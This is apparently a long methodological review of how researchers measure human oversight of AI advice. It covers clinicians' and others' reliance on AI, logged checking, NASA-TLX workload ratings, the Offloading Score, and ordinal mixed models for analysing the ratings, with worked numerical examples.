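The gap closes when one item in ten is wrong. When one in 100 is wrong, reader A is ahead by six percentage points. In 1,000 scans at that error rate, reader B accepts three of the ten wrong items and reader A accepts nine, but reader B also rejects 99 right items while reader A rejects 33. Reader B therefore avoids six harmful acceptances but makes 66 more needless rejections, or 11 for each harmful acceptance avoided. If a missed tumour is worse than 11 unnecessary follow-up scans, the hospital should still prefer reader B.

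Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of oversight quality. It depends on how many wrong items the researcher included, and it gives a missed tumour and a needless scan the same weight. It is better to report the share of correct advice each reader kept (97% for reader A and 90% for reader B) and the share of wrong advice each rejected (10% and 70%).

Even these figures are rough, because there were only ten wrong items. The plausible range for how often reader B accepts wrong advice is about 11% to 60%, and for reader A it is about 60% to 98%.

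The calculation for *w* = 1% also assumes that the readers would behave the same way with a program that is almost always right. They probably wouldn't, because people rely more on highly accurate automation. Reader B might accept five or six of every ten wrong items after a month without seeing an error. An experiment with many errors can show whether she can catch them when she has reason to look, but it may be poor evidence of whether she will keep checking at work.

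### Who takes part, and where

Most of the evidence on when people accept AI advice comes from people who don't do the job in question. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online for small payments. Only five of the 22 included a question about mental demand, so there is even less evidence on how workload relates to the quality of reliance.

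Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, but they may put in little effort and have nothing at stake. Students of the profession are a better substitute, though they lack experience. In the prescribing experiment, most students rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and only 6% had any training in electronic prescribing. They might find eight medicines much harder work than a senior doctor would, so their workload ratings probably apply to professionals less well than the finding that they deferred. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that both experts and novices become complacent about automation and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem. Van Zyl also cites a randomised trial in which qualified physicians followed wrong advice from a language model.

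Professionals are hard to recruit, and those who agree may not be typical. For *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, Mazur, Mosaly and colleagues (2019) invited all 852 eligible trainee physicians at an American medical school to a simulation, and 38 took part. Doctors who find time for a study may be less overloaded than their colleagues, which could bias a study of workload.

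The researcher must also choose between a real AI system and an imitation that gives prepared answers. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used imitations. An imitation lets the researcher decide which cases get wrong advice, and so spread it across easy and hard cases. With a real system, wrong advice often falls on the hard cases, because many of the cases the program gets wrong are also difficult for the doctor. A higher workload rating on those cases might then come from the case itself rather than the advice. An imitation's planted errors, however, may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

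Live work has real stakes and interruptions, but nobody can ethically give doctors false advice about actual patients, and the right answer may not be known for months. Researchers can still log checks and collect ratings on a ward, then test the same doctors with wrong advice in a simulator and compare how often they check in each place. If they check much more in the simulator, its error rates are probably too low.

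### When to ask for the rating

Manzey and colleagues asked for NASA-TLX ratings in the breaks between blocks. This disturbs the work very little, but each rating covers the whole block. In the block with the wrong diagnosis, the aid was right about the other six faults, so nobody could tell from the rating how demanding the wrong diagnosis was to deal with.

A rating after every case solves this problem. The researcher can then compare ratings between cases the doctor checked and cases she didn't, and between cases with right and wrong advice. But six scales for each of 40 cases means 240 marks, and a tired doctor may start marking the same place on every line. The questions may also make her think about her work more than she normally would. Asking one question about mental effort after each case, and using all six scales after each block, seems a good compromise.

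Whatever the interval, the participant should give her ratings before she learns whether she was right. If she has just found out that she prescribed a dangerous drug, her performance and frustration ratings will reflect her reaction to the mistake as well as the work itself.

### Recording what people check

Researchers usually measure checking by putting the evidence behind a click and logging the clicks. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the logs of the prescribing experiment to find whether each student opened the reference page for the drug in question, and what percentage of task time the student spent viewing reference pages. They used a percentage because the longer scenarios had five more medicines to look up.

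The measured rate of checking depends on which pages the researcher counts. Students opened at least one page in 65% of all scenarios without interruptions, but they opened the page for the dangerous drug in only 36%. Counting any page as a check would have made the students seem much more careful than they were.

In the life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which instrument readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis, and which were relevant but not essential. People opened about 94% of the necessary readings throughout the session, but fewer of the non-essential ones as it went on. They may have learned what they could safely skip rather than grown careless.

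A log also doesn't record the checking people do in their heads. When there were no alerts, students who hadn't opened the dangerous drug's page still avoided the error 43% of the time, perhaps because they already knew the drug or had read about it on another page. An experienced doctor would presumably need the reference even less, so she might look negligent in a log.

Researchers also can't assume that someone who opened the evidence understood it. Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In the prescribing experiment, 46% of the students who opened the right page despite incorrect alerts still missed the error. But reading a drug reference correctly takes skill, and 35% of those who opened the page when there were no alerts also missed the error, so much of this failure would have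 happened without bad advice.

Time spent on each piece of evidence can help measure checking. When the screen showed the wrong diagnosis, people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than before, while people who missed it spent about as long as usual. Before that fault, the two groups had spent similar amounts of time. The extra time may therefore be a result of noticing that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, in which case it doesn't show who checked more diligently beforehand.

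The share of task time spent checking can rise simply because a person reads slowly, or fall because she types slowly. It is also more prone to missing data than a count of clicks. Lyell and colleagues analysed it only for the 466 scenarios in which students had opened a reference, and had to drop 100 of them, mostly because a software fault had lost the task time.

Eye tracking can record where people look, so a study doesn't have to hide the evidence behind clicks, which would make checking more laborious than on an ordinary screen. But eye tracking can't distinguish a doctor who reads a warning from one who looks at it while thinking about something else.

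Asking people about their checking takes less work than logging it. Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025), in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to final decisions and too little to the thinking behind them. They propose a new questionnaire and draw on an existing one, not yet validated, with items such as "I checked the AI suggestions for errors". People may overstate how much they checked, especially when the instructions told them to check. Self-reports are still useful alongside a log because they can reveal checks made from memory.

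### Measuring reliance

Measures of reliance concern what people do with the advice, whether or not they checked it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's overestimates of their own ability affect their use of AI, defines two common ones:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions that at first differed from it

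Reader B accepted 30 of 40 items, so her agreement fraction is 75%, but she made six mistakes. A perfect reader, who accepted the 30 right items and rejected the ten wrong ones, would also score 75%. When the answer is a number, such as a dose, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A doctor who first chooses 100 mg, sees a recommendation of 60 mg and settles on 80 mg has a weight of advice of 0.5.

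*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures describe how much people rely on advice but not whether they should. To judge that, researchers have to analyze right and wrong advice separately. The simplest way is to count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance).

A newer pair of measures covers only cases in which the person and the program disagreed at first, so a person gets no credit for "following" advice that she would have agreed with anyway. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the program's answer, out of those in which she was wrong and it was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those in which she was right and the program was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found relative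 AI reliance in ten of their 22 experiments and relative self-reliance in nine.

But these measures can also leave out successful checks. Suppose reader B gave her own answer before she saw the advice. On the ten scans with wrong advice, she was right about six at first and kept her answer on five, so her relative self-reliance is 5/6, or 83%. On the other four, she had made the same mistake as the program, but she looked again and corrected two. Those two corrections are good oversight, but relative self-reliance doesn't count them because she and the program had agreed at first.

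Asking for a first answer also changes what the researcher is trying to measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that a study needs the person's own prediction to calculate how well she could have done by combining it with the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for one. However, *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, cites evidence that people over-rely less on AI when they have to commit to an answer first. A study that asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate deference in a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start. Giving that answer also adds work, so the workload ratings will not be typical either. Using separate cases without advice avoids both problems, but it shows only how often a doctor errs on her own, not what she would have answered without advice in a particular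 case where she received it.

Karraz and Shahin also point out that all measures that start from a logged recommendation leave out omission errors. When a program fails to flag a dangerous drug, it displays nothing, so the hospital's records show a doctor's mistake but not the program's part in it. To measure these errors, a researcher has to treat "no alert" as advice and know which drugs should have triggered an alert.

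### The Offloading Score

Accepting or rejecting advice is a clear event when a program marks a drug as dangerous. It is less clear when a programmer spends an hour working with a chatbot. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure how much of such work a person has handed to the AI. They record the screen, keystrokes and clicks, and a language model divides the recording into steps. Another model replaces each step that involved AI with the steps that an average person would have needed without it. If the actual work took *n* steps and the imagined version takes *m*, then

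Offloading Score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

If a developer took 12 steps with AI and would have needed 20 without it, the score is 8/20 = 0.4.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four hours. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score averaged 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the other, a statistically significant difference. The share of the code that came from AI did not differ significantly, and NASA-TLX ratings were almost identical, at 3.63 and 3.56.

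The researchers treat the flat ratings as a failure to detect reliance, but the index wasn't designed to measure reliance. Time pressure may have increased the workload about as much as the extra offloading reduced it. The experiment can't confirm this because the time limit changed both time pressure and offloading at once.

A more serious problem for research on checking is that the score cannot show when it takes more work than the AI saves. The model must replace every AI-assisted step with at least one human step, so *m* can never be smaller than *n* and the score can never be negative. Suppose a developer asks for a piece of code, reads it, finds a bug and asks for a correction. That makes four AI-assisted steps, when she could have written the code herself in two. The AI has doubled her work, but her score for this part of the task cannot fall below zero.

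Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge other limits, such as assuming that steps reflect mental effort and using an average person for comparison. They also recognise that offloading can be appropriate. They compared the score with how well developers could answer questions about their own code, and the correlation was −0.145, too weak to distinguish from chance with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when they left out a cluster of developers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Leaving out people who don't fit a trend will strengthen it, so the stronger correlation needs testing in a new study.

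### Measuring workload without a questionnaire

Researchers can also look for signs of workload in the body. These don't depend on a person's willingness or ability to report how she felt, and the researcher can record them while she works. But each responds to other things too:

| Measure | Usual change with mental effort | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Widens | Brightness of the screen or room, excitement |
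| Blink rate | Falls during demanding visual work | Type of visual task, tiredness, dry air |
| Heart rate | Often rises, with less variation between beats | Movement, caffeine, anxiety |
| EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) | Strength of certain rhythms changes | Blinking, muscle movement, sleepiness |

Fischer and Schraffenberger note that EEG and pupil measurement require considerable effort and expertise, which is one reason questionnaires remain so common.

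Mazur and colleagues compared workload ratings with blink rate in 38 physicians who reviewed test results in a simulated record system. Some used the ordinary version, and others used an improved one that put missed follow-ups in a separate folder with instructions for the next step. Physicians blinked 16 times a minute with the ordinary version and 24 times with the improved one, which suggests that the improved version was less demanding. Their weighted NASA-TLX scores were 53 with the ordinary version and 49 with the improved one, a difference that could be due to chance.

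The mental demand ratings, 66 and 53, agree with the blink rates, although the questionnaire total appears not to. The researchers tested six scales, so the difference in mental demand could be due to chance, but it fits the view that a total can hide a change in one scale. They also planned the study to detect a ten-point difference in the total, so it could easily have missed a four-point one. A single small study can't show how often ratings and physiological measures disagree. When they do, researchers should check the separate scales and the margin of error before deciding that either measure is wrong.

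Whatever physiological measure a study uses, the researcher still needs a log of the doctor's checks to interpret a low workload rating. The doctor's pupils, for example, may narrow both when the program does the searching for her and when she stops searching.

A secondary task measures spare capacity. The participant does a small extra job alongside the main one, and should do it worse if the main job becomes more demanding. In the life-support experiment, the extra jobs were to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and to click on an icon as soon as it appeared. With the most highly automated aid, participants immediately became better at recording carbon dioxide on time, but their clicking speed did not change significantly. A researcher who had used only the icon task would have found no sign that the aid freed any capacity. Perhaps remembering to do something at the right minute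 competes with diagnosing a fault in a way that reacting to an icon doesn't.

The secondary task can also change how people treat the advice. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A doctor who has to watch for an icon may therefore stop opening the drug reference, and the study will then have caused some of the deference it was meant to measure. A study that uses a secondary task should leave it out of some cases, so that the researcher can see whether it changed how often people checked.

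## How are workload ratings analysed with ordinal mixed models?

Suppose 20 doctors each judge ten cases with the prescribing program's advice and ten without it, and rate the mental demand of every case from 1 to 7. The researcher wants to know whether the advice made the work feel lighter. The 400 ratings are not independent, because each doctor gave 20 of them, and the steps between points on the scale are not equal. The obvious analysis, a *t*-test on the average rating in each condition, assumes both independence and equal steps. An ordinal mixed model assumes neither, though it makes some other assumptions.

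### Repeated ratings

Some people give high ratings on every scale and others give low ones, so ten ratings from one doctor contain less information than one rating from each of ten doctors. Suppose 20 doctors use the program, each rates ten cases, and stable differences between the doctors account for 40% of the variation. The average of their 200 ratings is then only as precise as an average of 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 43, independent ratings. An analyst who treats all 200 as independent gets a standard error less than half as large as it should be. If she compares these doctors with 20 others who work without the program, she may well mistake a difference in rating habits for an effect of the advice.

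When every doctor works both with and without advice, ignoring who gave which rating usually makes a real effect harder to detect. Comparing each doctor's ratings with and without advice would remove the differences between doctors, which otherwise add noise. Differences between cases also cause problems, because one unusually difficult case can raise 20 ratings at once.

### Uneven steps

An average also ignores the unequal steps between ratings. Most psychologists seem untroubled by this. For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three leading journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, such as those running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data used a *metric* model, which treats the steps as equal. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, gives the number of articles as 68.

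*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* also shows that a metric model can indicate a difference between conditions that don't differ, or miss a real difference. Most seriously, it can reverse a difference, so that the condition with the higher average rating has the lower felt workload.

An invented example shows how a reversal happens. Without the program, most doctors find the work fairly heavy, and they differ little. With it, some doctors check hard while others stop checking, so the spread of felt workload doubles and its average rises slightly. The share of doctors who answer 7 rises from 31% to 46%, but nobody can answer 8, however heavy the work felt. Meanwhile the share who answer 4 or less rises from 7% to 18%. The average rating therefore falls, from 5.93 to 5.81, although average felt workload rose. (The figures assume normal distributions with means of 2.0 and 2.3 and standard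 deviations of 1 and 2, with boundaries between the seven answers at −2.5, −1.5 and so on up to 2.5.)

The steps in this example are even, so a limited scale and a change in spread are enough to produce the reversal. Calling it a reversal assumes that felt workload follows a normal distribution. If the lower end of the unobserved scale were stretched far enough, the order of the two averages of felt workload would switch.

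Some rank-based tests also assume that the steps on a rating scale are equal, although many researchers choose them to avoid that assumption. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts each person's two ratings before ranking the differences, so a fall from 7 to 5 ranks above a fall from 4 to 3. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference. They found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps, and that 154 of those 319 were "non-parametric" tests. Cumulative link models, described below, appeared only ten times.

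### The case for a linear model

Researchers have a reasonable case for using linear models when the scale is long or the score is a total. The average of six ratings on 21 marks can take 121 different values, so it behaves much more like a continuous measurement than a single answer from 1 to 7 does. Uneven steps on the six scales may also partly cancel out, and the results are in scale points, which need no explanation. Syiem and Velloso report that researchers largely agree that metric models are wrong for single items but still disagree about totals. Liddell and Kruschke argue that averaging several items does not make the result metric.

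Much published work follows the lenient view. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, a study of people working with an industrial robot, averaged six 21-point ratings and ran an analysis of variance. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* fitted a linear mixed model to two averaged cognitive-load scores from each of 131 clinicians, who had assessed patients with and without an AI tool.

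In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) fitted linear mixed models to each NASA-TLX scale separately. Their participants took back control of a simulated car from its automation. Physical demand averaged about 1.7 in the reference condition, so many ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale. A linear model is least convincing there because it assumes symmetric errors.

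Using an ordinal model instead of analysis of variance can change the results. Syiem and Velloso re-analysed an experiment in which 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, under one of four conditions, and then rated their workload on nine scales. The original analysis of variance had found no differences on any scale. Using an ordinal model, they found that people who watched an avatar resembling themselves reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than people who practised the puzzle.

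This is weaker evidence for ordinal models than it looks. Syiem and Velloso compared each of three conditions with a fourth on nine scales, and in 27 tests chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. The two methods' confidence intervals for physical demand also differed only slightly.

A sensible rule is to use an ordinal model for each single scale, and to accept a linear model for the total if the total scores don't cluster at either end of the range and vary about equally in every condition. Fitting an ordinal model to the total does not make the total more meaningful, because the analyst still has to add the six ratings first.

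### From felt workload to a rating

The *cumulative link mixed model* is the main kind of ordinal mixed model. It assumes that the doctor's felt workload varies continuously on a scale nobody can observe. She answers 5 when her workload lies between two points on that scale, called *thresholds*, and 6 when it passes the upper one. Seven possible answers need six thresholds, which can be any distance apart.

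The model estimates the thresholds from the ratings. Syiem and Velloso explain this with a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of people answer 1, the first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of the distribution lies below that point. If another 15% answer 2, the second threshold is at −0.67, which has 25% below it. In practice, software estimates the thresholds and the effects together.

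The full model, for a rating *Y* and each threshold *k*, is

logit P(*Y* ≤ *k*) = threshold *k* − (condition effect + person effect + case effect)

The model is called "cumulative" because the left side concerns the chance of a rating of *k* or lower. The "link" is the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The model is "mixed" because it combines *fixed effects*, such as the average effect of advice, with *random effects*, which allow individual people and cases to differ from the average.

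Some researchers use a *probit* link instead, which assumes that felt workload is normally distributed around its expected value, whereas the logit assumes the similar logistic distribution. The two usually lead to the same conclusions, but probit effects are in standard deviations, and the same effect is typically about 1.7 times as large in logit units, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless the paper names the link.

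### An effect of −0.8

Suppose the threshold between ratings of 4 and 5 is 0 and the effect of AI advice is −0.8. For an average doctor with an average case, the person and case effects are both zero. Without advice, the logit of a rating of 4 or lower is 0, so ratings of 4 or lower and 5 or higher each have a 50% chance. With advice, the logit is 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8, so the chance of 4 or lower rises to 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 69% and the chance of 5 or higher falls to 31%.

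The odds of a rating of 5 or more have fallen from 1 to 0.45. Their ratio, e^−0.8 = 0.45, is the *odds ratio*. It does not mean that high ratings became 45% as common, since 31% is 62% of 50%. With invented values for the other five thresholds, the whole scale looks like this:

| Rating | Threshold just below it | Chance of this rating or higher, without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 95% | 90% |
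| 3 | −2 | 88% | 77% |
| 4 | −1 | 73% | 55% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 31% |
| 6 | 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 8% | 4% |

Subtracting neighbouring rows gives the chance of each rating. A rating of 5, for example, has a chance of 50 − 27 = 23% without advice and 31 − 14 = 17% with it. The odds ratio is 0.45 in every row, although the fall in percentage points ranges from 4 to 19.

Because the formula subtracts the effect, a positive effect means higher ratings, and R's *ordinal* package uses this convention. Some other programs add the effect instead, and would report the result above as +0.8. Checking the raw ratings should show which convention applies.

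The performance scale can cause similar mistakes. On NASA's version, a high rating means poor performance, but Azimi and colleagues treat higher ratings as better performance. An effect of +1 can therefore mean worse performance in one paper and better performance in another.

### How much people differ

The person effect in the formula is a *random intercept*, which shifts a doctor's felt workload up or down by the same amount with or without advice. The software usually assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates the spread of that distribution. It pulls each doctor's estimated effect towards zero, most strongly for doctors who gave few ratings.

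For example, a doctor whose random intercept is +1 has a 73% chance of giving a rating of 5 or more without advice and a 55% chance with it. For a second doctor, whose intercept is +3, the chance falls only from 95% to 90%. The odds ratio is 0.45 for both, but the second doctor would hardly notice the difference because she gives high ratings to almost everything.

For the same reason, the effect across a whole hospital is smaller than the effect for the average doctor. If the random intercepts have a standard deviation of 2, the share of all ratings at 5 or above falls from 50% to about 37%, compared with 31% for the average doctor. Papers should state which of the two effects they report.

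Researchers often summarise the differences between people with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variation that stable differences explain. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, for example, uses it to separate lasting differences between intensive-care physicians from variation between their shifts. In a logit model, the residual variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. Random intercepts with a standard deviation of 1, and no differences between cases, would therefore give an intraclass correlation of 1 / (1 + 3.29), or about 23%.

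A model with only a random intercept treats the effect of advice as the same for everyone, which is doubtful if some doctors check the advice and others don't. A *random slope* lets the effect vary between doctors. If the average effect is −0.8 and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.8, advice increases felt workload for about one doctor in six. Without the slopes, the analyst misses these doctors and is probably too certain about the average effect. But estimating slopes requires several ratings from each person both with and without advice. With 20 people, a model that includes every possible slope often fails to reach a stable solution.

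### One odds ratio or several?

The model above uses the same odds ratio at every threshold. This *proportional-odds assumption* is plausible if advice makes the work a little lighter for everybody, but it fails if advice lowers the workload for some people and raises it for others. Suppose the share of ratings at 3 or above falls from 80% to 70%, because some doctors stop checking, while the share at 6 or above rises from 20% to 30%, because others struggle to check. The odds ratio is 0.58 at the lower threshold and 1.71 at the upper one. A model with a single odds ratio would estimate it as near 1, and the researcher would report that the program has no effect on workload.

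Analysts can test the proportional odds assumption with the Brant test, or by comparing the fit of models with and without separate effects at each threshold. *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management* used the second method on experts' ratings of answers from AI models and from clinicians. Such tests miss real violations when there are few ratings and detect trivial ones when there are thousands, so it also helps to plot the observed share of ratings above each threshold.

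If the assumption fails, the analyst can let the effect of advice differ between thresholds, which Syiem and Velloso call a partial proportional-odds model. Another option is to let advice change the spread of felt workload as well as its average. The second option suits the example better because the doctors became more different from one another. The earlier example of a reversal would also need this option, because the standard ordinal model assumes an equal spread in all conditions. Not every program offers these extensions together with random effects.

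### Long scales, six questions and few people

An ordinal model needs 20 thresholds for a 21-point scale and 100 for a 0-to-100 scale. If 24 people rate eight conditions each, a 21-point scale has about nine ratings per mark on average, and some marks will have none. The software can skip unused marks, but thresholds that rest on one or two ratings are very uncertain. The analyst can merge neighbouring marks into perhaps seven groups, as long as she chooses the groups before looking at the effect. She can also require the thresholds to follow a regular pattern, though equal spacing would bring back the assumption of equal intervals that she wanted to avoid.

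Fitting one model per NASA-TLX scale gives six chances of a false positive. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), a study of assistance with puzzles, found a difference in temporal demand at p = 0.048 and none on the other scales. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by six and requires a p-value below 0.0083. The temporal demand result is well above that threshold, and none of the follow-up comparisons between pairs of conditions was significant.

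The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest p-value no greater than its rank × 0.05 / *m*. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. With seven tests, the limits run from 0.007 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest.

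Testing only the average across items avoids the problem but can miss differences on individual items. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), the effort that people predicted for tasks with AI did not differ from the effort that others reported when the five items were averaged, but it did differ on three of the items.

The number of people also limits what a study can detect, however many ratings each person gives. Researchers can estimate this limit by simulating data from the model they intend to fit. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, did so for 20 students who read computer code with and without a chatbot, and calculated an 80% chance of detecting a 5.9% change in reaction time. But the students responded to a vibration every three to five seconds and filled in the NASA-TLX only six times, once per task, so the calculation does not show how small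 a change in workload ratings the study could have detected.

Bayesian fitting helps with small samples and complicated models. The analyst states in advance which effects are plausible, as a *prior* distribution, and the software combines this with the data. For instance, a normal prior for the effect with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts the odds ratio between 0.14 and 7.1 with 95% probability. If every doctor who uses the program rates physical demand at 1, ordinary fitting pushes the estimated effect towards minus infinity, but the prior keeps it finite.

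Liddell and Kruschke preferred Bayesian methods for their flexibility and rich estimates, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a practical tutorial on using them in R. In a small study, the prior can influence the results, so the analyst should repeat the analysis with a different prior.

However the analyst fits the model, readers need the estimated effect with its interval, the link, the thresholds, and the standard deviations of the random effects. They also need the numbers of people and cases, and which end of the performance scale means good performance. The most helpful addition is a comparison of the predicted and observed percentages of people at each rating, with and without advice, which makes a poor fit easy to see.

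### Two published examples

*Searching Through Complex Worlds* (Lai, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate cumulative link mixed model to each NASA-TLX scale. The study didn't involve AI advice. Twenty-four people wore a headset that displayed virtual objects in a real room, and searched for a letter T among Ls. The eight conditions varied whether the room was plain or cluttered, whether the letters were at one depth or several, and whether people also had to count high-pitched tones. Each model included these three factors, their interactions and a random intercept for each person.

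The second task raised the ratings on all six scales, with effects from 1.78 for performance to 3.24 for frustration. All six would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. The effect on mental demand was clearly positive, at 2.60 with a standard error of 0.55, but its size is uncertain. If the estimate is a logit, the odds ratio is 13, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 39.

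The cluttered room and the varied depths slowed people's searches but did not significantly change any workload rating. With a standard error of 0.55, an effect as large as the −0.8 in the worked example would have reached significance only about three times in ten, so the room may well have made the search feel harder.

Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, used a Bayesian version of the model on data from 59 trainee teachers. They measured trust and confidence rather than workload, but a workload study could copy their design. Each teacher predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts, such as absences and earlier grades, and an AI model's prediction. Twenty-nine teachers saw the AI's prediction before they decided (the concurrent group), and 30 made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's (the sequential group).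 After each student, the teachers rated their trust in the AI's prediction and their confidence in their own decision from 1 to 7. They didn't learn whether their predictions were right.

The models had random intercepts for teachers and for the 25 rounds. These are the main estimates, with 95% intervals:

| Outcome | Sequential group compared with concurrent | Teacher disagreed with the AI, compared with agreed |
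|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.38 (−0.89 to 0.11) | −2.40 (−2.60 to −2.19) |
| Confidence | −0.77 (−1.46 to −0.12) | −0.33 (−0.51 to −0.14) |
| Size of error | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.13) | 0.26 (0.09 to 0.42) |

The interval for trust is more than twice as wide in the first column as in the second, although both come from the same 1,475 or so ratings. The second column mostly compares teachers with themselves, but the first compares 29 people with 30 others, so its precision depends heavily on the number of people.

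Deciding first lowered confidence without clearly changing accuracy. The large fall in trust is less informative, because Wang and colleagues did not assign disagreement at random. A teacher in the concurrent group who disagreed had, in effect, already decided not to follow the prediction, so she was unlikely to rate her trust in it as high. Students with unusual records may also have caused both the disagreements and the larger errors. Wang and colleagues also excluded outlying errors before fitting the model, which left errors of 0 to 4 grade points, although the largest mistakes are the most important ones to include in a study of oversight.

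In the concurrent group, average confidence was almost the same whether teachers agreed with the AI (5.93) or disagreed (5.94), yet the model estimated that disagreement lowers confidence. Teachers who were generally more confident may have disagreed more often. Their high ratings would then raise the average for disagreements, even if each teacher felt less confident than usual when she disagreed.

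### Workload as a predictor of checking

The same problem arises when a researcher asks whether workload predicts checking. Checking is now the outcome, and because a doctor either opens the drug reference or doesn't, an ordinary mixed logistic model is enough. The workload rating becomes a predictor, but it contains two kinds of information: how heavy a doctor generally finds her work, and how heavy this case was by her standards. The model should include them separately:

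logit P(doctor checks) = constant + *b* × (her average rating) + *w* × (this rating − her average) + person effect + case effect

Here *b* is the between-person effect and *w* is the within-person effect. They can have opposite signs. Suppose three doctors each judge equal numbers of quieter and busier cases:

| Doctor | Rating, quieter cases | Share checked | Rating, busier cases | Share checked | Average rating | Average share checked |
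|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 40% | 4 | 20% | 3 | 30% |
| Q | 3 | 60% | 5 | 40% | 4 | 50% |
| R | 4 | 80% | 6 | 60% | 5 | 70% |

Doctors whose average workload is one point higher check 20 percentage points more, but each doctor checks 10 percentage points less for every point their own workload rises. A researcher who fitted a single straight line through all six pairs of ratings and shares would find a rise of only two percentage points per point of workload, and would conclude that workload is barely related to checking.

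Both patterns are believable. Doctor R may find every case demanding because she is thorough, and still skip checks when the ward gets busy. The within-person result is the relevant one for staffing decisions. A manager who saw only the between-person result might conclude that a heavy workload is harmless, or even a sign of diligence.

A random intercept allows doctors to differ in how often they check, but if the predictor is the raw rating, its coefficient is still a blend of *b* and *w*. Some studies measure only one of the two effects. In the study of 131 clinicians, for example, the variable called workload was the number of patients each clinician assessed per week. It could show how busier clinicians differ from less busy ones, but not what happens to a clinician in a busy week.

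*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) relates workload to performance rather than to checking. The researchers split programmers' ratings into high and low at the median and used them to predict success, in seven models covering the six scales and their average. A split at the overall median would put someone who rates everything high in the "high" group on every task, so the result could reflect that person's rating habits as much as the tasks. The split also treats ratings just above and just below the median as opposites, while ignoring differences between ratings on the same side, such as a 6 and a 7.

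Using each doctor's average rating to separate the effects again assumes equal steps between ratings, because the ratings are ordinal. An analyst could first estimate each doctor's felt workload with an ordinal model and use that estimate instead. The average is also unreliable if it comes from only three or four cases.

The most awkward problem is that a doctor usually rates a case after she has finished it, so her rating includes the work of checking. This pushes *w* upwards. A negative *w* therefore probably understates how much heavy work discourages checking, and a positive *w* may only mean that checking made the case feel harder.

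## Does AI assistance lower professionals' workload?

Clinicians who use AI to draft their notes usually report a lower workload, but results are mixed for AI that issues warnings, reads scans or guides decisions. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) found this split in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals. Fifteen of the studies came from the United States, and 19 appeared in 2024 or 2025.

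Thirteen of the 21 studies concern *ambient documentation*, in which software listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. The draft is advice only in a loose sense, but the doctor is responsible for noticing if it is wrong, as she is when a prescribing program displays an alert.

### The pooled results

Gong and colleagues pooled results only for note-drafting tools, because the other studies differed too much to combine:

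| Outcome | Studies | Difference with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 SD | −3.64 to 1.07 |
| Temporal demand | 2 | −1.46 SD | −2.81 to −0.11 |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 SD | −2.16 to −0.42 |
| Documentation time | 2 | −0.24 SD | −1.10 to 0.61 |
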